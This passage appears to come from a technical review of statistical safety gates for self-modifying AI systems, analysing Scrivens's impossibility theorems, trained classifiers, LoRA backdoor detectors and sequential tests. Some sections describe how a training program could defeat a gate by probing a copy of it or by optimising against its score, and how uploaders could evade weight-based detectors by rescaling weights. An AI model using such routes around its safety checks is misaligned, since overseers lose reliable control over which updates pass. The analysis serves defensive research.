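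Scrivens acknowledges this exception and describes power laws as the practically relevant case. Tian and Ramdas had already recommended against power laws in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). They studied scientists who test an endless series of hypotheses and want to limit the chance of even one false discovery. One of their examples is a project that planned to examine 20,000 strains of genetically altered mice. If the hypothesis at each step is "this update is unsafe", a false discovery is an unsafe acceptance and a true discovery is a safe one. They proved that with bell curves, any power law makes the expected number of true discoveries finite, which is the bell-curve case of Theorem 1. They therefore recommended slower schedules and used 1/((n + 1) ln²(n + 1)), scaled to the chosen budget, as the default in their simulations. A lemma in their appendix contains the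 infinite sum needed for the exception. Scrivens's claim that the dual conditions have no precedent in hypothesis testing is therefore too strong.

The slow schedule gives up many safe acceptances in a run of known length. The next table gives the expected number of safe acceptances if every proposal is safe, for Δ = 1 and B = 1.

| Steps | Equal error rates, length known in advance | Slow schedule | δₙ proportional to 1/n² |
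|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 |

With the 1/n² schedule, the total number of safe updates accepted never reaches 4. The slow schedule has no such limit, but after a million steps it has accepted only as many safe updates as equal error rates allow in 100 steps. Clinical researchers face the same problem in platform trials, which can add new treatments while they run. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes that equal error levels require a known maximum number of hypotheses, while a schedule that spreads the allowed error over time leaves later hypotheses with less chance of success.

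For bell curves, a finite risk budget limits how fast safe acceptances accumulate, but eventually stops them only if the designer also requires a power law. For other distributions, the result depends on the largest likelihood ratio. In the example with four sizes, no observation is more than eight times as common among safe updates as among unsafe ones. Every gate that uses only the size therefore has a TPR of at most 8δ, so with B = 1 the expected number of safe acceptances is at most eight on any schedule, however long it runs. The logarithm of this largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) expresses as a maximum over all sets of observations. When this divergence is finite and the risk budget is too, even a slow schedule can't make the expected number of safe acceptances grow without limit.

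### The exponent and changing distributions

Scrivens claims in Theorem 3 that the exponent β in the bound TPR ≤ C·δ^β is the largest possible. For bell curves, Scrivens chooses the order 1 + 2/Δ², which gives β = 2/3 at Δ = 1. But the proof shows that ln TPR divided by ln δ approaches 1 as δ shrinks, which rules out only exponents above 1. Exponents between 2/3 and 1 also give valid bounds if the constant C is large enough. At Δ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, order 3 limits the TPR to 0.027%. Order 5, with an exponent of 0.8, limits it to 0.012%, much closer to the true maximum of 0.0087%.

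A weaker version of the claim is correct for another reason. For a fixed order, no single bound with an exponent larger than β can cover every pair of distributions whose Rényi divergence stays below some limit. For each small δ, one can construct such a pair in which some set of observations has probability δ among unsafe updates and a fixed multiple of δ^β among safe ones. But each δ requires a different pair, so the argument does not show how the TPR of any one system falls over a long run.

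The extension to changing distributions has a more serious problem. As the robot improves, its safe and unsafe updates may look different from before. Scrivens assumes that the Rényi divergence of some order α stays below a fixed limit at all steps, and concludes that any finite Σ δₙ forces a finite Σ TPRₙ. The bound TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β does hold at every step under this assumption. To add it up, however, Scrivens uses the inequality

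Σ δₙ^β ≤ N^(1−β) · B^β

where the sum covers the first N steps. The right-hand side grows with N, so it does not show that the infinite sum is finite. The conclusion is also false, because distributions that never change are a special case, and there the slow schedule has a finite Σ δₙ and an infinite Σ TPRₙ.

For power laws, the argument works when pβ > 1, which means p > α/(α − 1). This condition becomes harder to meet as α approaches 1. At α = 1.1, for example, it requires p > 11. Scrivens incorrectly gives the condition as p > α, and says that the gap between fixed and changing distributions closes as α approaches 1.

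The limit on the divergence also excludes a useful possibility. Suppose δₙ falls as 0.6/n² and the separation grows from 3.8 at step 100 to 7.1 at step one million. With bell curves, the gate can then accept half of all safe updates at both steps, and it can keep doing so if the separation keeps growing at this slow rate. A gate can produce this growth by collecting more evidence for each new decision. Scrivens proposes the ceiling N·TPR(B/N) as an alternative that does not require fixed distributions, but this ceiling uses the same trade-off curve at every step, so it does not limit a gate whose evidence improves.

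### When the share of unsafe proposals changes

The dual conditions leave out the base rate πₙ. With it, the expected numbers of unsafe and safe acceptances are

Σ πₙδₙ and Σ (1 − πₙ)·TPRₙ

A constant base rate between 0 and 1 changes the size of these sums but not whether they are finite. The ceiling of 87.2 assumes that every proposal is unsafe in the risk sum and safe in the benefit sum. With the simulated robot's 81% base rate, Δ = 1 and one expected unsafe acceptance in a million steps, the best gate would accept about 20 safe updates.

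Tian and Ramdas point out that using up part of the error budget on every test is wasteful when many of the hypotheses are false, which here means that many updates are safe. Their improved method moves along its schedule only at steps where the evidence is in a middle range, and in exchange it reduces the error level at every step by a fixed factor. It made more true discoveries in their simulations, but it requires the evidence at each step to be independent of the evidence at all other steps, or at least at sufficiently distant ones.

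A base rate that falls over time changes the result much more. Suppose πₙ = 1/√n, so that 10% of proposals are unsafe at step 100 and 0.1% at step one million. If δₙ falls as 1/n^0.6, then πₙδₙ falls as 1/n^1.1, which has a finite sum, so the expected number of unsafe acceptances is finite. A gate that ignores its input and accepts each proposal with probability δₙ has a TPR of δₙ. Because the sum of δₙ is infinite, the expected number of safe acceptances is also infinite, and even this gate meets both goals. The same argument works for any base rate that falls as a power of n, however small the power. If the base rates themselves have a finite sum, the gate can accept everything and still meet both goals.

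The difficult part is making the base rate fall. Smaller updates are less likely to turn a safe controller into an unsafe one, but they also achieve less. The robot's search for shorter trips may instead raise the base rate by taking it closer to obstacles, where small changes are more likely to cause a collision.

All these results assume that the training program does not take the gate into account. Suppose instead that it tests random candidates on its own copy of the gate and submits only the first one that passes. The gate then accepts every submission. With Δ = 1, δ = 1% and a base rate of 81%, 32% of the accepted updates are unsafe, the same share as without the copy. But the number of unsafe updates accepted per 100 submissions rises from about 0.8 to 32. A budget that counts only submissions therefore misses almost all of the risk, and it has to count every candidate the program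 tests on the copy.

Even if the designer counts every candidate, the bound can fail when the program searches for changes that raise the gate's score. With two bell curves, a gate with δ = 1% accepts measurements above 2.33. If the program finds a way to raise the measurement of unsafe updates by 2.33 without making them safe, half of them pass. The 1% figure was correct for random updates but does not apply to the ones the program now proposes. To restore the bound, the designer would have to measure δ on those updates, and again whenever the program learns more about the gate.

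## What trained classifiers achieve, and why training accuracy misleads

The limits described so far apply to the best possible test. A trained classifier has to learn from labelled examples and can do much worse. Scrivens trained classifiers for the simulated robot with 240 parameters, which stays safe after only about 19% of random changes. The oracle runs each candidate along 15 routes of 200 time steps and labels it unsafe if the robot's centre ever enters an obstacle.

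### Eighteen gates for one robot

Scrivens built three gates for this task and ran each for 500 steps. Gate A is a small neural network that learns from 200 labelled updates and then never changes. Gate B has the same design but retrains every 50 steps on all the data collected so far. Gate C combines a control barrier function, which measures how close the robot is to a forbidden region, with an estimate of the safety boundary that adapts during the run.

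| Gate | Average δ | Average TPR | Sum of δ over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed network) | 37% | 42% | 183.6 |
| B (retrained network) | 2% | 1% | 13.5 |
| C (barrier function) | 9% | 5% | 45.2 |

Gate A barely distinguishes safe updates from unsafe ones. Gates B and C accept a larger share of the unsafe updates than of the safe ones, so accepting updates at random would have worked better. Gate B's low δ is also misleading, because the gate accepted nothing after step 42. If its δ had already summed to 13.5 by then, it averaged about 32% while the gate still accepted updates. The first retraining was due at step 50, and the new network probably learned to reject everything, which is correct 81% of the time with the robot's usual mix of updates.

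Scrivens then trained five standard kinds of classifier on 300 examples and tested them over 200 steps, and next trained fifteen configurations on 1,000 examples. Those fifteen and the three purpose-built gates make up the eighteen in the paper's headline claim. Their input was the 13-number summary of the controller, all 240 parameters, or both together. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | Input | Training examples | Training accuracy | Sum of δ | Sum of TPR |
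|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | not specified | 300 | 86.7% | 51 | 66 |
| Linear support vector machine | not specified | 300 | 59.0% | 53 | 85 |
| Linear support vector machine | 13 numbers | 1,000 | 56.4% | 88 | 112 |
| Logistic regression | 240 parameters | 1,000 | 71.8% | 53 | 74 |
| Nearest neighbours | both | 1,000 | 68.6% | 59 | 91 |
| Deep network | 240 parameters | 1,000 | 100% | 52 | 66 |
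| Deep network | both | 1,000 | 100% | 57 | 70 |

The deep networks labelled every training example correctly, but their false acceptance rates summed to 52 and 57. The network with the sum of 52 had an average δ of 26% over 200 steps and a TPR of only 33%. The best ratio of TPR to δ in the table is 1.6, for the support vector machine trained on 300 examples. At the robot's base rate, a gate with that ratio would reduce the unsafe share of accepted updates from 81% to 73%.

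These rates may be wrong, because the columns may not contain sums of rates. Every entry is a whole number, which would be unlikely for sums of rates. In the third row, for the first deep network, 88 and 112 add up to 200, and 112 is 56% of 200, almost the same as the training accuracy. We would see this if the network had accepted all 200 updates and the columns counted unsafe and safe acceptances. If so, 44% of the updates it accepted were unsafe, but its δ is unknown. Some totals for another robot exceed 200, which supports reading that robot's entries as sums of rates, unless its run was longer. The gates look poor whether the entries are counts or sums of rates.

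Scrivens also tested a Gaussian Bayes classifier and took its failure as evidence that overlap, not the choice of classifier, causes the problem. But this classifier is optimal only if both groups follow bell curves and the estimated averages and spreads are exact, so its failure doesn't show that a better classifier would fail too.

### Other robots and synthetic data

Three more experiments used robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a jointed arm called Reacher (496 parameters), a swimmer (1,408) and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah (1,824). Each classifier learned from 500 labelled updates. A controller counted as safe if its average reward exceeded a threshold, such as −20 for the arm, so "unsafe" here means only that the controller performed badly.

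The separations between safe and unsafe updates were 0.091 for the arm, 0.059 for the swimmer and 0.062 for the runner. None of the classifiers did well. Logistic regression had sums of 46 for unsafe updates (δ) and 65 for safe ones (TPR) on the arm, 81 and 91 on the swimmer, and 173 and 166 on the runner. On the runner, all five classifiers had a higher sum for unsafe updates than for safe ones.

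The small separations do not fully explain these results. If the arm's sums are rates over 200 steps, logistic regression accepted 23% of unsafe updates and 33% of safe ones. At a separation of 0.091, the bell-curve formula allows a classifier that accepts 23% of unsafe updates to accept only 26% of safe ones. The classifier may have found a difference that the averages miss, the result may be chance, or the columns may be counts rather than rates. The classifiers also had very little data, with 500 examples for up to 1,824 parameters.

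For a cleaner test, Scrivens generated artificial updates, each with 50 measurements that follow bell curves, and set the separation directly. Scrivens used 1,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. The last column below applies the bell-curve formula to the reported δ.

| Separation | δ of best classifier | TPR of best classifier | Highest possible TPR at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 54.7% | 62% |
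| 1.0 | 28.4% | 65.3% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 22.0% | 77.8% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 18.5% | 86.4% | 87% |

At separations of 1.0 and above, the best classifier performs about as well as any gate can. It slightly exceeds the maximum at 1.5, which chance can explain. Scrivens still counts every classifier here as a failure, including the Neyman–Pearson test.

### Why a fixed cutoff always fails

They all fail because their cutoffs are fixed. If the distribution of updates doesn't change, a fixed cutoff gives a constant δ. Any constant above zero adds up to infinity over unlimited steps, so the gate violates the first dual condition whether δ is 18.5% or one in a trillion. No run of 200 or 500 steps can demonstrate this directly, because a finite number of rates always has a finite sum, so Scrivens extrapolates from the constant rate.

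The experiments therefore do not test the impossibility theorem, which concerns gates that become stricter according to a power law. Scrivens fitted power laws to gates A and C and found exponents of 0.26 and 0.02, far below the required value of more than 1, but those gates were not set to become stricter. A more informative experiment would lower the permitted δ and measure the remaining TPR. For example, at a separation of 2 and a risk budget of 1 over 500 steps, δ must be 0.2%. The best gate then accepts 19% of safe updates, down from 86%, but is still usable.

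Scrivens did vary the error rate in a smaller test in the theory paper, with four kinds of classifier, six values of δ and three separations. None of the 72 combinations exceeded the bound from Hölder's inequality, and the classifiers reached between 52% and 94% of it. The bound is proven, so no true TPR can exceed it, and the test mainly checks that the code works.

There is also little information about how much the classifier results vary by chance. Scrivens repeated the main proof-based experiments with five random seeds, but reports the classifier experiments for only one.

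### Gates that run the controller

Safe reinforcement learning methods let a system learn by trial and error without breaking safety constraints. Scrivens adapted three of them into gates for the 240-parameter robot. One follows constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected number or severity of violations. Another uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose growth indicates that the system is becoming unstable. The third is a shield, which rejects candidates that violate a constraint. Each gate ran for 200 steps, once with short test drives and once with full access to the oracle.

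| Gate | Short drives: sum of δ | Short drives: sum of TPR | Full oracle: sum of δ | Full oracle: sum of TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO-style | 17 | 49 | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov-style | 34 | 108 | 52 | 37 |
| Shield | 54 | 146 | 0 | 78 |

With full access, the CPO-style gate and the shield make no false acceptances because they effectively run the oracle. Scrivens measured 410 milliseconds per oracle check, which is fast enough to be practical for this small robot. The Lyapunov-style gate gets worse with full access, which suggests that its rule measures something other than safety as the oracle defines it. At the same update size, Scrivens's proof-based gate accepted no updates.

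The shield's results are further evidence that the columns are counts. A shield with a perfect oracle can accept every safe update, which would give a TPR sum of 200, but the reported figure is 78. That makes more sense as the number of safe updates among 200 proposals. With short drives, the shield's two entries add up to 200, as they would if it had accepted every proposal.

### Four reasons why training accuracy misleads

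A classifier can memorise its training labels without learning anything about safety. The deep network with 240 inputs has about 41,000 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 labels to fit. Even a linear rule, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has 241 adjustable numbers here, enough to reproduce any labelling of 200 typical examples, including one decided by coin flips.

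With 1,000 examples, a linear rule can no longer memorise every label, but it still memorises a lot. Suppose the labels are coin flips and least squares chooses the weights. On average, the prediction for each training example then contains a share h = 241/1,000 of that example's own label. If the inputs follow bell curves, the expected training accuracy is about

Φ(√(h / (1 − h))) ≈ 71%

Logistic regression on the 240 parameters had a training accuracy of 71.8%. Nearly all of that could be memorisation, and only testing on held-out updates can show whether any of it generalises.

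Even accuracy on new updates can hide a dangerous gate, because it averages two kinds of error:

accuracy = π(1 − δ) + (1 − π)·TPR

If 1% of updates are unsafe, a gate that accepts everything is 99% accurate and has a δ of 100%. For the robot, 81% of updates are unsafe, so a gate that rejects everything is 81% accurate, which is higher than the training accuracy of most of Scrivens's classifiers. Their training sets therefore probably had a more even mix of safe and unsafe updates than the robot produces, so their accuracy would differ in use.

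The proposals also drift away from the training data. Scrivens's random updates change each of the controller's 240 parameters by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical update has a length of about 0.15. If each accepted update becomes the starting point for the next, 100 accepted updates in random directions move the controller about 1.5 from where it began. That is ten times as far as a typical training example, in a region where the classifier had no labeled training data.

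A text safety classifier's error rate can depend heavily on the test data. *HyperSafe* (2026), which proposes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier. The classifier missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in one collection, AdvBench, and 53.6% in another, BeaverTails. The proposed method missed only 0.1% in BeaverTails, but it had been trained on other examples from that collection.

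Finally, the search may favour updates that the classifier gets wrong, even if the training program never tries to raise the gate's score. Suppose the classifier misses only the unsafe updates that make the robot pass very close to a table leg, and the search favours these updates because they shorten the trip. If they make up 1% of random unsafe updates but 20% of unsafe proposals, δ rises from 1% to 20%.

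### How many test cases a low error rate requires

To estimate δ properly, an engineer has to test the finished gate on new unsafe updates from the same source as the future proposals. If the gate accepts none of n independent cases, the true δ can still be above zero. A gate with error rate δ passes such a test with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

δ ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a classifier accepts none of 300 unsafe cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false acceptance rate δ is at most 1%. A bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 unsafe cases with no false acceptances, and a single false acceptance among them would raise the bound to about 0.016%.

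The base rate of unsafe updates determines how many updates the oracle has to label. If 81% are unsafe, finding 30,000 of them takes about 37,000 labels, or a little over four hours at 410 milliseconds each. If only 1% are unsafe, it takes three million labels and about two weeks. For a language model whose safety check requires human judgement, collecting either number of labels would be expensive.

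Reusing the test set weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tests up to 20 gates on the same 30,000 cases, learns only whether each gate passed, and stops at the first clean result. Any of the 20 might pass by luck, so the bound must cover all of them. It rises from 0.01% to ln(20 × 20)/30,000, or 0.02%.

More detailed feedback weakens the guarantee much more. If the developer learns the exact number of false acceptances each time, they can use those numbers to design the next gate. After 20 such reports, a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of results is only about 0.7%. If the developer can see which cases the gate got wrong, they can build a list of those cases into the next gate, and a clean result then proves nothing.

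Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their method compares a classifier's score on the training data with its score on the holdout, a set of examples kept back for testing. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise, it reports the holdout score with random noise added. Each answer then reveals little about individual test cases, so the holdout remains useful for many more questions. But the noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of a single case. With 30,000 cases, it would make a δ of 0.01%, or three cases, very difficult to measure.

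### Does a classifier need impossibly many training examples?

Scrivens also argues that a classifier would run out of training data. Scrivens claims that to reach δₙ ≤ c/n^p at step n, the number of training examples has to grow at least in proportion to d·n^(2p), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For p = 2, the requirement grows as n⁴. This growth is polynomial, though the paper calls it exponential at one point.

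The argument starts from a standard result in learning theory. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

true error ≤ training error + √((d·ln(2m/d) + ln(2/η))/m)

Scrivens sets this bound equal to half the permitted error and solves for m, the number of examples. That many examples are enough to guarantee a low error, but not every classifier needs that many, because the true error can be far below its upper bound.

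The claim is also false as stated, since a gate that rejects everything has δ = 0 without any training. The earlier one-parameter system gives a more useful counterexample. In that system, an update x is drawn from a standard normal distribution and is safe if it is below 1. Suppose an engineer knows that all values below some threshold are safe, but not where the threshold is. After seeing one safe example at x = 0, the engineer can build a gate that accepts only updates with x ≤ 0. This gate has δ = 0 and accepts 59% of safe updates.

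Another problem is that the standard result concerns the overall error, not δ. When safe and unsafe updates overlap, the overall error cannot approach zero however many examples there are, but δ can if the gate becomes strict enough.

The high false acceptance rate in Scrivens's simulation comes from the overlap between safe and unsafe examples and from the cutoff, so it is not evidence of a shortage of examples. The simulation used logistic regression with a separation of 0.5 and five new labels per step. According to the formula, the classifier had too few examples at all 200 steps. Its false acceptance rates summed to 41.17, or about 21% per step. But even with unlimited data and equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, logistic regression at this separation would have a false acceptance rate (δ) of about 40%.

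A weaker version of the claim holds for testing. If the tester's only evidence is the gate's results on labelled updates, then by the rule of three the tester needs about 3n^p/c unsafe test cases to establish δₙ ≤ c/n^p. A constant supply of k cases per step provides only kn by step n, which is eventually too few for any p above 1. With p = 2, c = 0.6 and 1,000 new unsafe cases per step, the tester has too few cases after step 200.

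### Classifiers that read the weights of real models

Since early 2026, several research groups have trained classifiers to detect harmful changes to much larger models. Most of these classifiers examine LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. People share these adapters online, and the people who run hosting sites may want to screen each one without running it.

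The best reported result is for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size and shape of its weight changes. For each of three language models, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, using part of this set to choose the cutoff. Each classifier made no errors when tested on 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters.

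This result is much better than any in Scrivens's experiments, and it shows that classifiers on weights can work when the harmful change has a recognisable pattern. However, detecting 50 backdoored adapters without a miss supports only an upper bound of about 6% on δ for each model. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training adapters. The researchers assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but they note that an attacker could try to spread the change more evenly across the weights.

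In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 image-model adapters from CivitAI, a website for sharing image models, and trained a classifier to distinguish adapters for adult content from others. Using the raw weights, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.920, which is the probability that a random adult-content adapter gets a higher score than a random harmless one. But the adult-content adapters tended to contain larger changes, and a classifier that used only the size of the change in each layer did about as well. When the researchers rescaled all test adapters to the same size, the AUROC fell to 0.832.

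If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.920 corresponds to a separation of about 2 standard deviations, and 0.832 to about 1.4. At δ = 1%, the TPR would fall from 37% to 17%. An uploader could cause this drop by multiplying the weights by a constant, without knowing anything else about the classifier.

The researchers' own method runs the model on random noise and measures its internal activity without producing an image. It was more robust, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943, after the same rescaling. They also tested it on adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations. For three image models, it detected all 18, 34 and 74 of these adapters respectively, and wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the other adapters. Because the samples were small, the rule of three supports upper limits on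 δ of only about 17%, 9% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

A classifier may be able to avoid the problem with size without running the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses the main direction of an adapter's weight changes, which stays the same when someone rescales them. The researchers report that this signal also survives added noise and reduced numerical precision. They recommend using it alongside other screening checks.

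All these detectors look for a particular kind of training or hidden behaviour, which is a narrower task than recognising unsafe updates. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a language model's safeguards. In *HyperSafe*'s tests, LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, with some of the largest increases after training on instruction-following and commonsense tasks. A detector that correctly recognises the training data as harmless would accept those updates.

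## Statistical tests with one error budget for the whole run

In a statistical test of the candidate's behaviour, the tester can always get more information by driving the robot through more new layouts, whereas a 13-number summary of the parameters contains the same information however long a gate analyses it.

### Testing on data that did not choose the candidate

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh developed an early method of this kind, high-confidence policy improvement, in 2015. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, often at random with set probabilities. Berducci and Grosu (2022) explain in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the method estimates a new policy's performance from data collected by another policy. It then calculates a lower bound on performance that holds with high probability, and accepts the new policy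 only if this bound meets a chosen standard.

The estimate relies on importance weights. Suppose the incumbent turns left at an obstacle in 20% of cases and right in 80%, while the candidate would turn left in 40% and right in 60%. Each recorded trip with a left turn then counts as 2 trips, and each with a right turn as 0.75. The weighted average estimates how well the candidate would do without letting it drive, which helps when a trial could end in a crash. However, the incumbent must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. The robot's network always gives the same output for the same sensor readings, so an engineer would have to add randomness for this method to work.

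Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to learning algorithms in general with the Seldonian framework. The user supplies a permitted error probability and a measure of harm, g, for which values above zero are unacceptable. The designer must build an algorithm that returns a harmful solution with no more than the permitted probability.

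Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The algorithm splits its data into two parts, using the first to select a candidate and the second to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm. It returns the candidate only if this bound is zero or below. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and a self-modifying system would keep the incumbent. The data are split because testing the candidate on the same data used to select it would understate its harm, as with a reused test set.

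Suppose the robot may collide in at most 1% of layouts and the permitted error probability is 5%. By the rule of three, 300 new layouts without a collision are just enough to accept a candidate. One collision raises the upper bound on the collision rate to about 1.6%, so the result is "No Solution Found". A candidate that collides in one layout in a thousand would pass this test 74% of the time.

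The bound has to suit the data. Seldonian algorithms often use Student's t-test, which adds a multiple of the measurements' standard deviation to their average and is exact only if the average follows a bell curve. It can fail badly when collisions are rare. If the robot drives through 20 layouts without a collision, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the collision rate is also zero. Yet a candidate that collides in 5% of layouts has a 36% chance of getting through 20 layouts without a collision.

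Thomas and colleagues tested their framework on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies from three to six months of data. Thomas and colleagues note that the framework cannot prevent harmful behaviour that the user never thought to measure.

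Chittepu and colleagues applied the same design to language models. They used human comparisons of responses to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They then trained the candidate to maximise helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on harm, to make it likely to pass the final test on separate prompts. In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a permitted error probability of 10%, every candidate passed and none proved unsafe on a large held-out dataset. Even if the trials were independent, 30 trials without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, and these trials were not independent because they resampled the same data.

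The guarantee covers only the average harm score. If 99 responses score −5 and one scores +100, the average is about −4, which meets a limit of zero even though one response was extremely harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### One budget for many tests

A Seldonian test with a 5% error probability applies the same δ to every candidate, so it will eventually pass an unsafe one if it tests enough of them. The preprint *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) divides a single risk budget among all the tests in a run. It uses a statistical certificate in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need before each change.

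The tester first chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each case and a distribution of cases. Let U be a system's average score on that distribution. At attempt k, the tester compares a candidate c with the incumbent s. The candidate's true gain is

μₖ = U(c) − U(s)

The evidence has to refute the null hypothesis that μₖ is zero or negative. An error therefore means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, including a harmless change that has no effect.

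Attempt k gets an error share αₖ, and the shares must add up to at most the budget B. One choice is αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which gives 2.5% to the first attempt, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third. Over infinitely many attempts, these shares add up to exactly 5%.

The training program may use any earlier data to invent and screen candidates. Before each test, the tester must fix the candidate, incumbent, score and sampling rule, then number the attempt and set aside its share of the error budget, αₖ. The tester draws new cases only after completing these steps. Failed or interrupted attempts still use up their share, and restarting the computer must not reset the count.

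The proof that this controls the whole run takes two steps. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a valid test accepts it with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened at earlier attempts. The probability that attempt k produces an error is therefore at most the average value of αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. So

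P(any non-improving acceptance) ≤ Σ E[αₖ] ≤ B

With B = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted update in the run raises U, provided that U stays the same and no update can alter the test, its data or the record of the budget. The attempts need not be independent.

This guarantee holds even against a search that would defeat a fixed classifier. A copy of the test does not help the training program choose what to submit, because the program cannot predict which cases the tester will draw later. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent still passes with probability at most αₖ, regardless of how the program found it.

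Fresh draws from a fixed pool of cases are also valid, but then the guarantee covers only the average over that pool. After many attempts, the training program might overfit to the pool, and the score there could rise without any improvement elsewhere.

### A betting score that allows early stopping

A tester who repeats an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first success gives a bad candidate several chances to pass. Wu and colleagues use a score that remains valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

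The score works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets a fraction λ of the current amount on the candidate doing better than the incumbent on the next case. The result multiplies the money by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score on that case minus the incumbent's. With λ = 0.2, a clear win multiplies the money by 1.2, a clear loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

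If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gambler has no advantage and the average amount of money never exceeds 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, which happens with probability p. The average final amount is then at least p/α. This average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most α. This result, Ville's inequality, lets the tester accept the candidate the first time the score reaches 1/α.

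At the first attempt, α is 2.5% and the score has to reach 40, which takes 21 clear wins in a row with λ = 0.2. At the tenth attempt it has to reach 2,200, which takes 43. The bet can also be too large. A candidate with a true gain of 0.10 might win 55 of 100 comparisons and lose 45, but with λ = 0.2 the score would then be 0.99, slightly below where it started. The tester can average the scores from several values of λ, as long as the tester chooses the values and their weights in advance.

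### What the evidence costs

For a test with a fixed number of observations, Wu and colleagues give a number that is always enough. If the true gain is μ and the tester accepts a probability q of missing it, the test needs more than

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/q))²

observations, each of which compares the candidate with the incumbent on one case. The next table uses αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)] and q = 10%, so the test accepts a candidate with the stated gain at least 90% of the time.

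| Attempt | Error share αₖ | Observations for a gain of 0.05 | Observations for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 | 236,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,000 | 503,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000005% | 30,000 | 755,000 |

The error share falls by a factor of 50 million between the first attempt and the ten-thousandth, but the number of observations only triples. Dividing the gain by five, however, multiplies the number of observations by 25. These numbers are sufficient, but a test that takes account of how little the results vary can need fewer observations.

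A tester who knows the length of the run in advance can use fewer observations by dividing the error budget equally among the attempts. For 100 attempts, each test of a gain of 0.05 then needs about 14,600 observations, or 1.46 million in total. The decreasing shares need about 1.8 million, but they allow the run to continue past 100 attempts.

A gate that increases its samples in this way can meet both dual conditions without a proof about the candidate. Its false acceptance rates add up to at most 0.05, and at every attempt it accepts at least 90% of candidates with a true gain of 0.05 or more. As long as such candidates keep coming, the expected number of good acceptances grows without limit. Scrivens's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the gate's evidence stays equally informative, whereas here the separation grows with the square root of the number of observations.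 Raising the separation from 3.8 at step 100 to 7.1 at step one million, as in the earlier example, requires only about 3.5 times as many observations per test.

However, a system scored by the same U throughout the run can improve by 0.05 at most 20 times, because U cannot exceed 1. Later gains have to be smaller, and at a gain of 0.005 even the first test needs about 946,000 observations. A gate that compares harm with a fixed limit, as a Seldonian test does, avoids this problem because a safe candidate does not have to outperform the incumbent.

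### When acceptances run out

If the evidence for each test cannot grow, acceptances eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 for tests whose likelihood ratio has an upper limit. Let P(z) be the probability of obtaining evidence z from the actual candidate and Q(z) the probability of obtaining it from a reference candidate with no gain. Suppose P(z) is never more than K times Q(z), and that the test accepts the reference candidate with probability at most αₖ. If a(z) is 1 when the test accepts and 0 when it rejects, then

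P(accept) = Σ a(z)·P(z) ≤ K · Σ a(z)·Q(z) ≤ K·αₖ

Summing this over all attempts limits the expected number of acceptances to K·B. The same reasoning gave the earlier limit of eight safe acceptances for a gate that uses only the size of an update. The proposition extends this reasoning to candidates and error shares that depend on the run's history.

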